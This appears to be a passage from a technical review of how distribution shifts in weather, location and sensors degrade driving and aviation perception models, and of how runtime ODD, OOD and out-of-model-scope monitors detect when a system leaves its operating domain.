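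Fog doesn't improve a camera's view, but the two datasets show different streets and traffic, so the fog images may contain easier objects. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, found a difference of this kind within ACDC. A detector they trained on all its weather conditions scored 53 AP in fog and only 32 in clear weather. They found that the clear images contained more small objects and more objects of the difficult kinds.

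The robustness measure that Mahin and colleagues use hides this warning sign because it counts any improvement as a drop of 0%. Some of their scores also depend on very few objects. Their night images contain 22 trucks, which determine a quarter of the night score because the average weights four classes equally. For cars alone, YOLO11m's score fell 22% at night, from 83 to 65, while its four-class average fell 54%.

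Matched scenes avoid the problem. In a simulator, engineers can record how every car and pedestrian moves and replay the same scene in fog, which Shapiro and colleagues consider practically impossible with real sensors. If there are no matched scenes, a second model can help. Testers train a reference model on the new conditions and run both models on the same new images. The drop then splits into two parts:

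total drop = (old score − reference score) + (reference score − new score)

The old and new scores are the frozen model's scores before and after the change. The first bracket measures the *difficulty* of the new conditions, which affects even a model trained for them. The second measures *unfamiliarity*, or how much the frozen model loses because it never trained in those conditions. If the new images happen to show easier or harder objects, the difficulty changes but the unfamiliarity changes much less, because both models are tested on the same images.

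### What simulated fog and rain leave out

Most simulated fog comes from a formula in which an object's light fades with distance while the fog adds light of its own:

*I* = *J* × *t* + *A* × (1 − *t*), where *t* = exp(−β × *d*)

Here *J* is a pixel's colour in clear air, *A* is the colour of the fog, *d* is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. *FogDrive* (2026) applies the formula to images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that supplies the distance for each pixel. The paper defines visibility as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast. With a visibility of 100 m, a car 50 m away keeps 22% of its contrast and a car 25 m away keeps 47%.

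The formula assumes that fog has the same density and colour everywhere, so it can't produce the bright halo around a headlight. Many robustness benchmarks use simpler image filters, which, according to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), prioritise controlled variation over physical realism.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares models' scores on filtered images with their scores on real bad-weather images from ACDC. Across all filters, the two scores had a correlation of 0.76, so models that did well on the filters mostly did well in real conditions. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between a brightness filter and real night images. The frost filter predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than the fog filter did.

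Rain is harder to imitate because it changes the whole scene. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) rebuilt its rain effect after finding that the first version made images sharper, whereas real rainy images are softer than clear ones. The new version includes overcast light, a shiny wet road, scattering in the air and droplets on the lens. In *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026), image-labelling models generally scored closer to their clear-weather results on two older kinds of synthetic rain, so a developer who tested only on those might have concluded that rain has little effect.

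People's judgements of realism also don't establish whether simulated fog is a good test for a detector, which may respond to different features of the image than people do. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), 22 people compared two kinds of simulated fog and preferred the newer one in 93% of 440 comparisons. FogDrive's developers didn't simulate fog for radar because they thought a synthetic model would add an artefact instead of reproducing a real failure.

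Matching scenes also leaves out how weather changes people's behavior. When a simulator replays a sunny scene in rain, the pedestrians walk at the same pace and nobody opens an umbrella, so the test isolates the effect of rain on the image.

### Weather: difficulty and unfamiliarity

Systematic tests in fog date back to Foggy Cityscapes (2018), for which Sakaridis and colleagues added simulated fog to street images taken in clear weather. Test sets with real fog are still fairly small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions one, Foggy Driving, with 101 images.

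Shapiro and colleagues report the figures needed to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. They used REIN, a segmentation model built on a large pretrained network, which labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. They trained one version on clear ACDC images only and a reference version on all conditions. They scored both by mean IoU, which measures how closely the labelled regions match the true ones, averaged over the classes.

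| Test images | Trained on clear images | Trained on all conditions | Cost of unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.57 | 78.82 | 0.25 |
| Fog | 83.48 | 85.53 | 2.05 |
| Rain | 78.65 | 82.35 | 3.70 |
| Snow | 76.97 | 82.54 | 5.57 |
| Night | 57.81 | 62.12 | 4.31 |

The clear-trained model scored about 21 points lower at night than in clear weather. Only 4.31 of those points were due to unfamiliarity. Even the model trained on night images lost the other 16.45, so most of the drop came from the difficulty of night scenes themselves. The split is approximate because ACDC has few night images, and a reference model trained on more of them might do better. In snow, the clear-trained model's score dropped by less than two points, but unfamiliarity lowered the score more there than in any other condition.

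Weather categories that make sense to people may not suit a model. When Shapiro and colleagues added real fog images to a detector's clear-weather training data, it scored 44.6 AP in fog. It scored 51.4 when they added snow images instead, and 51.1 with rain images. These results give some experimental support to Ryan and McDermid's warning that human descriptions of the conditions are a poor guide to where a model works. Developers also can't tell from a row labelled "fog" in an ODD table which images to collect.

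A detector's confidence may not reveal a loss of accuracy. Mahin and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between the confidence a detector attaches to its boxes and the share of those boxes that are right. YOLO11m found only 5 of the 22 trucks at night, yet its calibration error was lower at night (0.014) than in clear weather (0.021). The measure covers only the boxes a detector draws, so a truck it misses completely does not affect it.

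### Geography: German car sizes in America

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, studied detectors that use LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces and returns a cloud of points. They trained one, PointRCNN, on the KITTI dataset, recorded around Karlsruhe. It scored 82.5 AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 for nearby, unobstructed cars in KITTI, but 11.9 on the Waymo dataset, recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. A reference detector trained on Waymo scored 85.3 there, so the American cars were no harder to detect, and the whole drop came from training on KITTI instead of Waymo.

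Wang and colleagues took detectors trained on other datasets and tested them on KITTI. With the IoU threshold lowered to 0.4, these detectors did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, because they had found the cars but drawn boxes of the wrong size.

LiDAR measures only the sides of a car that face it, so a detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data. At the time, the best-selling car in Germany was a compact about 4 m long, and in the United States it was a pickup about 5 m long. Suppose a detector trained in Germany receives LiDAR points from the back of a pickup that is 5.3 m long, 2.0 m wide and 1.9 m high. It puts the rear bumper in the right place but draws a box of 4.2 × 1.8 × 1.5 m. Viewed from above, the box covers 7.6 of the pickup's 10.6 m², an IoU of 0.71, which is enough to count as a correct detection. In three dimensions it covers 11.3 of 20.1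 m³, an IoU of 0.56, which counts as a miss. The KITTI detector's actual scores on Waymo were also much lower in three dimensions (11.9) than from above (45.2).

KITTI and Waymo also differ in their LiDARs and weather, so the drop alone doesn't prove that car size was responsible. To isolate the effect of size, Wang and colleagues gave each detected box the true dimensions of its car and left its position and direction unchanged. The score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. This somewhat overstates how well the detector could perform in use, where the true sizes would be unknown. On Argoverse, another American dataset, the corrected score was 65.7, higher than the 57.8 of a detector trained on that dataset.

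Realistic corrections recovered less. Rescaling the cars in the German training data to the average American size and then training further gave 53.3. Training further on ten labelled American scenes instead gave 70.9. Adding the average size difference to each box gave only 16.2, because the detector already makes its boxes slightly larger for bigger cars, so the addition can overcorrect.

The detector applied what it had learned in Karlsruhe, where a certain pattern of points on a rear bumper usually belonged to a short car. In Phoenix the same pattern often belongs to a long car, which makes this a concept shift. The output is wrong in America, unlike the accurate reports of white lines in roadworks, but the cause is similar because a rule that held where the developers tested no longer holds. An ODD that listed only roads and weather would not have excluded the new conditions, because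 it would not cover the size of other cars.

### Geography: streets a model remembers

A model can also become fitted to particular streets. NAVSIM is a standard benchmark for planners that turn sensor data directly into a path for the car. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) report that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They redivided the data so that each area was used only for training or only for testing, and trained each planner separately on the old and the new division, with three training runs per division for some planners. They compared the two versions of each planner on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on these scenes, but the old division's training data often included the same places, recorded on other drives.

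Without that advantage, the planner DiffusionDrive fell from 87.5 to 81.4 points out of 100, and the stronger DrivoR fell from 93.2 to 89.7. A planner with no cameras or LiDAR, which can't recognise a place, lost 1.5 points, so other differences between the two training sets explain only a small part of the drop. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 m in the same direction, and 0.7 elsewhere.

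The planners' internal maps show that they had memorized road layouts. The original version of DiffusionDrive predicted road outside the cameras' view almost as accurately as road within it (an IoU of 0.65 against 0.66). In one scene, the original versions of the planners left out a drivable area that was visible to the cameras, apparently because the map labels for that place also lacked it. A planner that has memorized a street might still follow the old layout after roadworks have changed it, though Poh and colleagues didn't test this.

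Löwens and colleagues (2026) found no drop in performance when they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, using a benchmark that partly consists of artificially re-rendered views. But when Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested two other planners on the original recordings, both lost about 11 points there and less than one point in other cities. Re-rendering may make a place harder to recognise, but nobody has established whether this explains the different results.

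A model's knowledge of local traffic rules may be harder to transfer to new places than its ability to describe a street. In *ScenePilot-4K* (2026), a vision-language model trained on 200,000 samples from China described scenes in Europe, the United States, Japan and Korea consistently well. It was less reliable at predicting the right driving action, which depends more on local conventions.

### A camera mounted half a metre lower

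Carmakers like to use one perception model in several vehicles, but a camera sits lower on a small car than on an SUV. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) recorded the same CARLA scenes with two sets of six cameras. One set was positioned as on a typical SUV, and the other was 50 cm lower and closer together, as on a subcompact car. Traffic, weather and cameras were identical. The table gives mAP, with the detectors trained on the lower cameras as the reference.

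| Detector | SUV cameras, trained on them | Lower cameras, trained on them | Lower cameras, trained on SUV cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 63.3 | 61.1 | 50.8 |
| DETR3D | 51.6 | 46.1 | 29.7 |
| BEVDet | 44.2 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| PETR | 46.8 | 43.6 | 14.9 |
| StreamPETR | 57.5 | 52.7 | 17.3 |

For PETR, difficulty accounts for 3.2 points, because other cars block more of a low camera's view, and unfamiliarity accounts for 28.7. This is the opposite of the pattern at night. Embacher and colleagues attribute the variation between detectors to the detectors' designs. BEVFormer starts from a fixed grid of points on the ground around the car and uses the cameras' known positions to find each point in the images. PETR adds learned position information to the image features, which seems to become fitted to one camera setup.

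Changing a camera's field of view can be worse. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) rendered identical scenes for 14 camera setups. Three of their four detectors almost completely failed when the field of view changed to one they hadn't trained on. These detectors were weak even on their own setups, averaging between 9 and 16 mAP, so the size of the loss may not carry over to a commercial system. A detector trained on a mixture of six setups still scored 38%, 48% and 71% lower on three new setups than detectors trained for those setups.

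Bader and colleagues also propose a measure of the distance between two setups, based on the number, position, direction and field of view of the cameras. For three detectors, the measure was fairly good at ranking new pairs of setups by the performance loss they would cause, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, but for the fourth the correlation was only 0.10. A carmaker could use such a measure to decide which vehicles to test first. A supplier's assumption about camera height is clearly worth writing down.

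### A different LiDAR

LiDARs differ in range, field of view, point density and sensitivity to reflected light, as *AutoExpert* (2025) notes when explaining why a detector trained on one dataset did poorly on another. The datasets usually come from different places too. A reference model trained on the new dataset helps separate the difficulty of its data from the original detector's unfamiliarity with it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a detector trained on the Lyft dataset fell from 87.3 AP on Lyft to 23.9 on nuScenes, which has a sparser LiDAR. A detector trained on nuScenes scored only 38.1 there, so 49.2 of the 63.4 points lost were due to harder data and 14.2 to unfamiliarity.

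Better sensors can also raise a detector's score on a dataset it wasn't trained on. The detector trained on nuScenes scored 73.4 on nuScenes and 89.0 on Lyft when its boxes were evaluated in bird's-eye view.

The HeLiPR dataset allows a cleaner comparison because several LiDARs observed the same scene. *LightLoc++* (2026) uses it to test models that estimate a vehicle's position from the point cloud. All did reasonably well on the LiDAR they had trained on. When the LiDAR changed, FlashMix became much less accurate, while LiSA remained reasonably accurate.

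Some tasks transfer well. *UniFlow* (2025) covers scene flow, the estimation of how each point moves between two scans. Training standard models on several datasets together consistently improved their results, and point density made little difference. The researchers suspect that detection transfers less well partly because it depends on categories whose definitions vary between datasets. If one dataset counts a pickup as a car and another as a truck, a detector can score lower even when it perceives the pickup just as well.

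### Have large pretrained models narrowed the gap?

Shapiro and colleagues list methods from 2022 for labelling images in bad weather, which adapted a model with unlabelled bad-weather images from ACDC and reached a mean IoU of 56 to 65 on the ACDC test set. REIN, a later method, reached 77.6 without using any such images. The images originally used to pretrain its network probably included rain and snow, so bad weather may not have been new to the network even though the driving data contained none.

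The benefit depends on the data used for the final training. *U-SEG* (2026) tested DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model that had done very well in a robustness competition. On two driving datasets it mostly did worse than ResNet50, a basic older network, but on a more varied dataset a small version of it did much better than ResNet50. The researchers blame the lack of variety in the driving images. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) similarly found that a model that flags complex driving scenes worked better on a new dataset when trained on 63,000 scenarios from varied places than when trained on 200,000 from a single area.

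*GeoWAM* (2026) reports one of the strongest planning results against the general pattern. Its planner learned to drive only from NAVSIM and then planned paths for nuScenes scenes. Extra pretraining on the geometry of driving videos cut its collision rate from 0.24% to 0.12%, and it beat every planner in the comparison that had trained on nuScenes. However, the test included no new cities, because nuScenes comes from Boston and Singapore and NAVSIM includes both. Poh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a planner with no visual input did well on nuScenes, so a good score there is weak evidence of visual understanding.

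*Fail2Drive* (2026) compares how well models drive a simulated car on familiar routes and on routes that contain new situations. SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, scored highest on familiar routes among the models that use sensors, but its score fell by 23.1% on the routes with new situations. The score of TransFuser++ fell by 16.5% and that of HiP-AD by 15.1%. Pretraining appears to have helped more with recognising a scene than with deciding how to drive through it.

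### Accuracy scores and danger

Average precision gives the same weight to a missed car in a side street as to one directly ahead, but the danger of an error depends on how it affects the vehicle's driving. The box that is a metre too short for the American pickup in the earlier example lowers the score equally whether the car is following the pickup or meeting it head-on. When the car is following, the missing metre is at the pickup's front, so the car still brakes at the right distance from the rear bumper. If the car meets the pickup head-on and waits to turn behind it, the missing metre is at the pickup's rear, and the car could start about a metre too early.

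Planning scores reflect hazards more directly because they depend on where the car would go. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero, for example because its path left the road, rose from 5.4% to 10.6% without the remembered streets. However, the planned paths were only compared with recordings, and no car drove them. Poh and colleagues also found that a planner could drive well with a poor internal map.

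An unchanged score can be equally misleading, even when the scenes are matched and the model is frozen. Suppose engineers photograph 1,000 places on a motorway just before roadworks begin, and again after a crew has painted yellow lines that lead into another lane. The lane detector places the white lines correctly in 990 images both times, so its score doesn't change. If the engineers instead score the same outputs against the lane that traffic must follow, the detector is right in 990 images before the roadworks and in none afterwards.

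Fail2Drive includes a planner, PlanT 2.0, that gets the positions of surrounding objects directly from the simulator, so it doesn't have to recognize them. It had the highest score on familiar routes, 86.4. On the new routes its score fell by 25.0%, putting it behind TransFuser++, which relied on its own camera and LiDAR.

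## Experiments with monitors that detect domain exit

Engineers can check a model's output against the correct answer in a test but not in service, so they add runtime monitors, which check conditions, inputs or outputs during operation and can reject an output. Dario and colleagues sort monitors into three kinds by what they check, and built one of each for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

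### How the three kinds work

An *ODD monitor* compares current conditions with the written limits. Engineers turn each row of the ODD into a rule and connect it to a sensor that measures the condition. If any rule fails, the monitor rejects the input before the model runs. For the landing aircraft, one rule is that the runway must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, and a satellite positioning receiver could supply the distance. Because the rules are ordinary software, engineers can verify and certify them. The monitor can also use a boundary derived from recorded data by checking each new state against the affinity threshold.

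An *OOD monitor* compares the input with the training data. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe a simple version, which Dario and colleagues adapted. It calculates four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which stands in for contrast. If *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey shade *i*, out of 256 shades, then

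entropy = −Σ *p*(*i*) × log₂ *p*(*i*)

Dividing by the maximum, 8, gives a score between 0 and 1. An image in a single shade scores 0, and one that uses 16 shades equally scores 0.5. The engineers fit a curve to the training images' scores for each property and cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. In use, the monitor rejects any image whose score for any property falls outside the remaining range.

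An *out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor* looks for signs that the model is making an error. Dario and colleagues ran their model on the training images, kept only the correct detections, and recorded the numbers that the last layer before the output produced for each one. They sorted these into clusters and drew the smallest box around each cluster. For example, if the layer produces two numbers, and they range from 2 to 4 and from 7 to 9 in one cluster, a new detection with the values 3 and 8 is inside that cluster's box. A detection with the values 3 and 5 is outside it, so the monitor rejects that detection unless another box contains it. Other OMS monitors use the model's confidence, disagreement between several models, or inconsistencies over time, such as an object that keeps appearing and disappearing.

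These monitors differ in whether they can detect a correct output in the wrong conditions:

| Monitor | What it compares | White lines in roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Measured conditions with the written limits | Rejects the input if the ODD excludes roadworks and the car can recognise them |
| OOD | The input with the training data | May reject the input if cones and yellow paint change the properties it measures |
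| OMS | The model's internal values or output with those of correct results | Probably accepts the output, because the detector has found the white lines in the usual way |

A second sensor would not necessarily help. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes monitors that compare a model's output with LiDAR points or with images from another camera. Two cameras pointed at the roadworks would both show the white line in the same place, so comparing them might not reveal the problem. The survey also mentions a monitor that turns highway code rules into logical checks. A check that yellow lines take priority could reject a path along the white ones, though the car would still need to detect the yellow lines.

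### Why a perfect OOD monitor still misses errors

The term "out-of-model-scope" comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for an input *x* and Ω(*x*) is the true answer, the model scope is the set

D_f = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

A perfect OMS monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. Retraining the model will probably change the set, and therefore the perfect monitor. A perfect OOD monitor depends only on the training data, so it stays the same for any model.

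Guérin and colleagues tested how well OOD detection works as a stand-in for error detection. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two neural networks. Some sets showed kinds of object the network had never learned, and others contained altered or deliberately misleading images. Since the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate an OOD monitor that made no mistakes. Even with new kinds of object, where every answer on an unfamiliar image is wrong by definition, this perfect monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, and it missed more with the other sets.

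In one experiment, a network classified 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers brightened them moderately. At those rates, it would make 63 errors on 1,000 ordinary images and 196 on 1,000 brightened ones. A perfect out-of-distribution monitor would reject all the brightened images, which would catch 196 of the 259 errors (76%) but also reject 804 correct answers.

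The choice of test can also change which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, the one based on boxes was clearly the most cautious at catching errors, but it did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. They also improved this monitor by leaving out training images that the network misclassified, because such images stretch the boxes. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

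For the roadworks image, the true answer Ω(*x*) depends on the standard the developers set. A perfect OMS monitor must accept the image if the detector's task is to find the white lines, and reject it if the task is to find the lane that traffic must follow. Nobody could build the second monitor from training images in which the white lines always marked the lane to follow.

### Three monitors on the same runway images

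The ODD in the experiment by Dario and colleagues has four conditions. The runway has distinctive markings and is fully visible, the aircraft is inside the "landing cone" of exactly one runway, and it is clear daylight with no fog or rain. The cone sets limits on six quantities:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
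| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The ODD monitor checked images only against this table, because the dataset had no information about weather. The researchers split the training images inside the cone, about 64% of the original set, into 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and some of these images were outside the cone.

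The researchers counted the model as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it closely (an IoU below 0.7). They then used three metrics, each a share of all test images:

- *Safety gain*: the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- *Residual hazard*: the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- *Availability cost*: the model is right and the monitor rejects the image.

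The share of images that a monitor rejected is the sum of its safety gain and its availability cost. The paper's tables leave out this share and the error rates calculated from it, which change how the results look. The last three columns below show these figures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Model wrong on rejected images | Model wrong on accepted images |
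|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | – | 20% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 22% | 20% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 21% | 20% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 38% | 18% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 24% | 18% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the model's errors, but they rejected 41% of the images to do so. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The model was still wrong on 18% of the images they accepted, compared with 20% when there was no monitor.

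Leaving the landing cone hardly predicted error. The ODD monitor rejected about 453 images, and the model was wrong on about 102. At the overall error rate, it would have been wrong on about 92. A difference of ten images could easily be due to chance. Many of the rejected images may have been only slightly outside the cone, and a runway looks much the same from just beyond 3 nautical miles as from just within. The result doesn't show whether conditions the monitor didn't check, such as fog or missing markings, predict error.

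Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement one another, because their safety gains nearly add up when combined. This is weak evidence, since the gains from three monitors that rejected images at random would nearly add up too. Only the OMS monitor clearly picked out errors. The researchers say the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical systems.

### Severe fog

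In a further experiment, the researchers altered the test images with five filters, including fog, blur and noise, at three strengths each. The recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not respond to the changes. The OOD monitor responded strongly to fog:

| Fog | Model wrong | Images the OOD monitor rejected | Images rejected although the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
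| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 15.0% |
| Light | 24.2% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| Medium | 26.1% | 78.6% | 58.7% |
| Severe | 29.3% | 94.7% | 66.6% |

In severe fog, the monitor rejected about 95% of the images, although the model was right on 71%. It caught 96% of the errors, but rejecting 95% of images at random would catch about as many. The monitor detected fog well but could barely tell which foggy images the model would get wrong. The fog was simulated with an image filter, and such filters can be a poor guide to how models perform in real fog.

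The OOD monitor did badly with moderate frosted blur. The model's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected only 19.4% of the images, about as many as without blur. The four simple properties that the monitor measures evidently don't capture every change that affects a model's accuracy.

Under heavy noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images overall but on only 36% of those that the OMS monitor rejected, so most of the rejected images were ones the model had got right. This is probably because the monitor checks the internal values for each runway the model detects. When the model finds no runway, there are no values to check and the monitor accepts the image. An OMS monitor of this type may therefore be least useful when a model misses objects completely.

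### Is it a false alarm to reject a correct output?

The ODD excludes fog, so every correct detection in severe fog was a correct output outside the ODD. The availability cost counts each rejection of such an output as a mistake.

There is a good case for counting the rejection of a correct output as an error, even outside the ODD. If a monitor rejected correct outputs in fog, a pilot landing there would lose a working aid when it is most needed, and Guérin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a monitor is to reject wrong predictions. Hodge and colleagues also warn that too many alarms will slow the system and make operators distrust it. Suppose a car spends 2% of its driving outside the ODD, and its monitor gives an alarm for 95% of that time and for 5% of the rest. Justified alarms then take up 1.9% of all driving and unjustified ones 4.9%, so a driver would be right to ignore the alarm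 about 72% of the time it sounds.

The researchers know that the model was right on 71% of the foggy images only because they had the correct answers, which a pilot doesn't have. The model's developers had trained it only on clear images. Hodge and colleagues accept that an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily unsafe, but the safety case gives no guarantee for it. They also criticise researchers who treat an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector's accuracy as a measure of safety.

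Whether an alarm is false depends on what the monitor is for. The metric considers only whether the model was right, so it gives the same verdict in three very different cases:

| Case | Output | Verdict of the metric on a rejection | What the rejection achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lines on an open, dry motorway | Correct | Availability cost | Nothing; this is a false alarm |
| Runway in fog that the ODD excludes | Correct | Availability cost | Enforces the ODD but loses a usable result |
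| White lines in roadworks | Correct | Availability cost | Stops the car from following the wrong lines |
| Lane lines misplaced in heavy rain | Wrong | Safety gain | Stops the car from using a wrong position |

The metric is misleading in the roadworks case because it penalizes rejecting the white lines and treats accepting them as harmless, even though accepting them takes the car out of its lane. Dario and colleagues took their metrics from earlier work that considers the whole system, and simplified them to judge single images. That was reasonable for runway detection, where the main concern is an error in the box. Testers of a lane detector would also have to record whether each scene was inside the ODD and whether using the output would have been hazardous.

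If an ODD excludes fog, a monitor that rejects a correct output in fog is working as intended. If its owners find the loss of availability too high, they should test the model in fog and extend the ODD if the results are good enough. Making the monitor less sensitive would restore availability without providing any evidence of how the model performs in fog.

An OOD monitor is harder to defend when it rejects an input over a difference irrelevant to the task. Hodge and colleagues cite the example of a robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings. Under a black ceiling, a monitor may report an unfamiliar scene, although the ceiling's colour doesn't matter for avoiding obstacles. A monitor can also miss a difference that does matter, when an object with a different meaning has a familiar texture or shape. A white line that no longer applies is an extreme case because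 it looks exactly like one that does.

### Flight tests with a drone

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested an ODD monitor and got a very different result. They were preparing for air taxis that check a landing site for people before touching down. In October 2022 they flew a six-rotor drone over an airfield near Cochstedt, where an ML component searched the camera images for mannequins used in place of people.

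The ODD for the ML component was narrower than the operational domain of the aircraft:

| Condition | Aircraft | ML component |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |

A geofence, a virtual boundary on the map, also limited both to the airfield. Satellite positioning gives height above a standard model of the Earth's surface, so to check the altitude rule, the monitor had to subtract the height of the terrain, which it got from a map. A "safety switch" treated detections as trustworthy only if neither the ODD monitor nor an OOD monitor raised an alert.

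The team deliberately broke the limits on some of the 12 flights, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45°. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 images, and these 587 contained 684 mannequins. Over all flights, 74% of the detections were correct and the component found 51% of the mannequins, compared with 96% and 87% inside the ODD. The component must therefore have done much worse outside the ODD. If half of the mannequins were in images from inside the ODD, it found about 15% of the others.

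Leaving the ODD predicted error here, whereas leaving the landing cone did not, probably because the aircraft went further beyond the limits in this experiment. A person covers far fewer pixels from 80 m than from 50 m, and a tilted camera shows people from an angle that may be rare in the training images. An ODD boundary can predict error well in a test with large departures and poorly when most departures are small. Torens and colleagues don't report how many correct detections their monitor would have discarded, so its loss of availability can't be compared with the 15.9% in the runway experiment.

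For the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge score never rose above 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it, so a threshold between these values would have separated the two groups completely. The result is encouraging for one simulated fault, which a monitor limited to the other three properties would have missed.

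### A weight estimate with a validity flag

A monitor's result can also be sent with the model's output, leaving the response to the receiving system. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) describes a component from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA that works this way. Helicopters have no sensor for their weight, so operators add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and load, with a cautious margin. The component estimates the weight during take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, using 25 readings of each taken half a second apart.

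Along with each estimate, the component outputs "validity=True" if the inputs are inside the ODD and "validity=False" if they aren't. Rules on the flight parameters determine the flag. The developers can make the ODD narrower than the range of the sensors where they have too little data or the model performs poorly. The written ODD then includes some of what they have learned about the model scope, roughly as Ryan and McDermid recommend.

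On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, within the permitted 3%. For a helicopter with a maximum of 5,000 kg, that is 95 kg. Valot and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 1,811 samples to be 99% confident that the average error in service would be within 5% of the measured average. This calculation holds only if flights in service have the same mix of conditions as the test flights.

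A flag of "True" or "False" doesn't establish whether a particular estimate is accurate. The model limits its output to the range between the helicopter's empty weight and its maximum take-off weight, so its estimate for an overloaded helicopter would be no higher than the permitted maximum. The flag would still read "True" if all 14 parameters were within their limits.

Valot and colleagues don't report how often the flag is "False" in practice. They plan a separate OOD detector but have not yet integrated it, and the draft aviation standard they follow doesn't cover the kind of learning the detector uses.

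### What to do after a domain exit

Most studies of monitors don't examine what the system should do after an alert, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. The obvious response is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the rejected component. This is often difficult because many vehicles have no other way to perceive their surroundings. Designers then usually have the vehicle brake or hand control to a person. A handover is dangerous if the situation needs a fast reaction, and an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a collision.

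Sometimes the system can repair the input instead, for example by removing haze from an image or using a backup sensor. This could help in fog but not in roadworks, where nothing is wrong with the image. The survey also suggests making an answer less specific when the model's confidence is low, so that "car" or "truck" becomes "vehicle". A lane detector could similarly report a "painted line" without classifying it as the edge of the lane, and the planner would need other evidence before following it.

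An early warning makes all of these responses easier. Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels before the ODD boundary, so a pilot has time to act. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes a monitor that learns to predict whether a system is about to leave its ODD from a sequence of observations. For roadworks, a map or an advance warning sign may provide the warning more simply. An operator can also act before a journey starts, as Waymo does when it restricts its driverless cars in bad weather.

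In the DLR design, a warning light comes on when the monitor filters out images, and a counter shows how many it has filtered out in the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the camera image and can abort the landing. The team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights tested how well the monitor sorted images but not whether the response was safe.

Designers also have to decide when the ML component may resume. EASA's guidance expects a system to deactivate the component and have a means of recovery, but Torens and colleagues point out that it leaves open whether the component can be reactivated. If it can't, a single gust that tilts the camera would disable the component for the rest of the flight. If it can resume immediately, it may switch on and off repeatedly near a limit. For example, if lane keeping requires a visibility of 100 m and fog makes the visibility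 vary between 95 and 105 m, the car would hand over control to the driver every few seconds. Engineers can prevent this by switching lane keeping off below 100 m and allowing it back only after a full minute above 130 m, although lane keeping is then available less often.

Fallbacks can also run out. An air taxi that can't confirm that its landing site is clear could hover and look again, ask a remote pilot for help, or fly to another site. Torens and colleagues note that false detections become dangerous once these options are exhausted, particularly if they occur in many places at once. Domain exits caused by weather pose the same danger. Fog over a city would put every air taxi there outside its ODD at about the same time. There may then be too few remote pilots to help them all, and the alternative landing sites would be in fog too.

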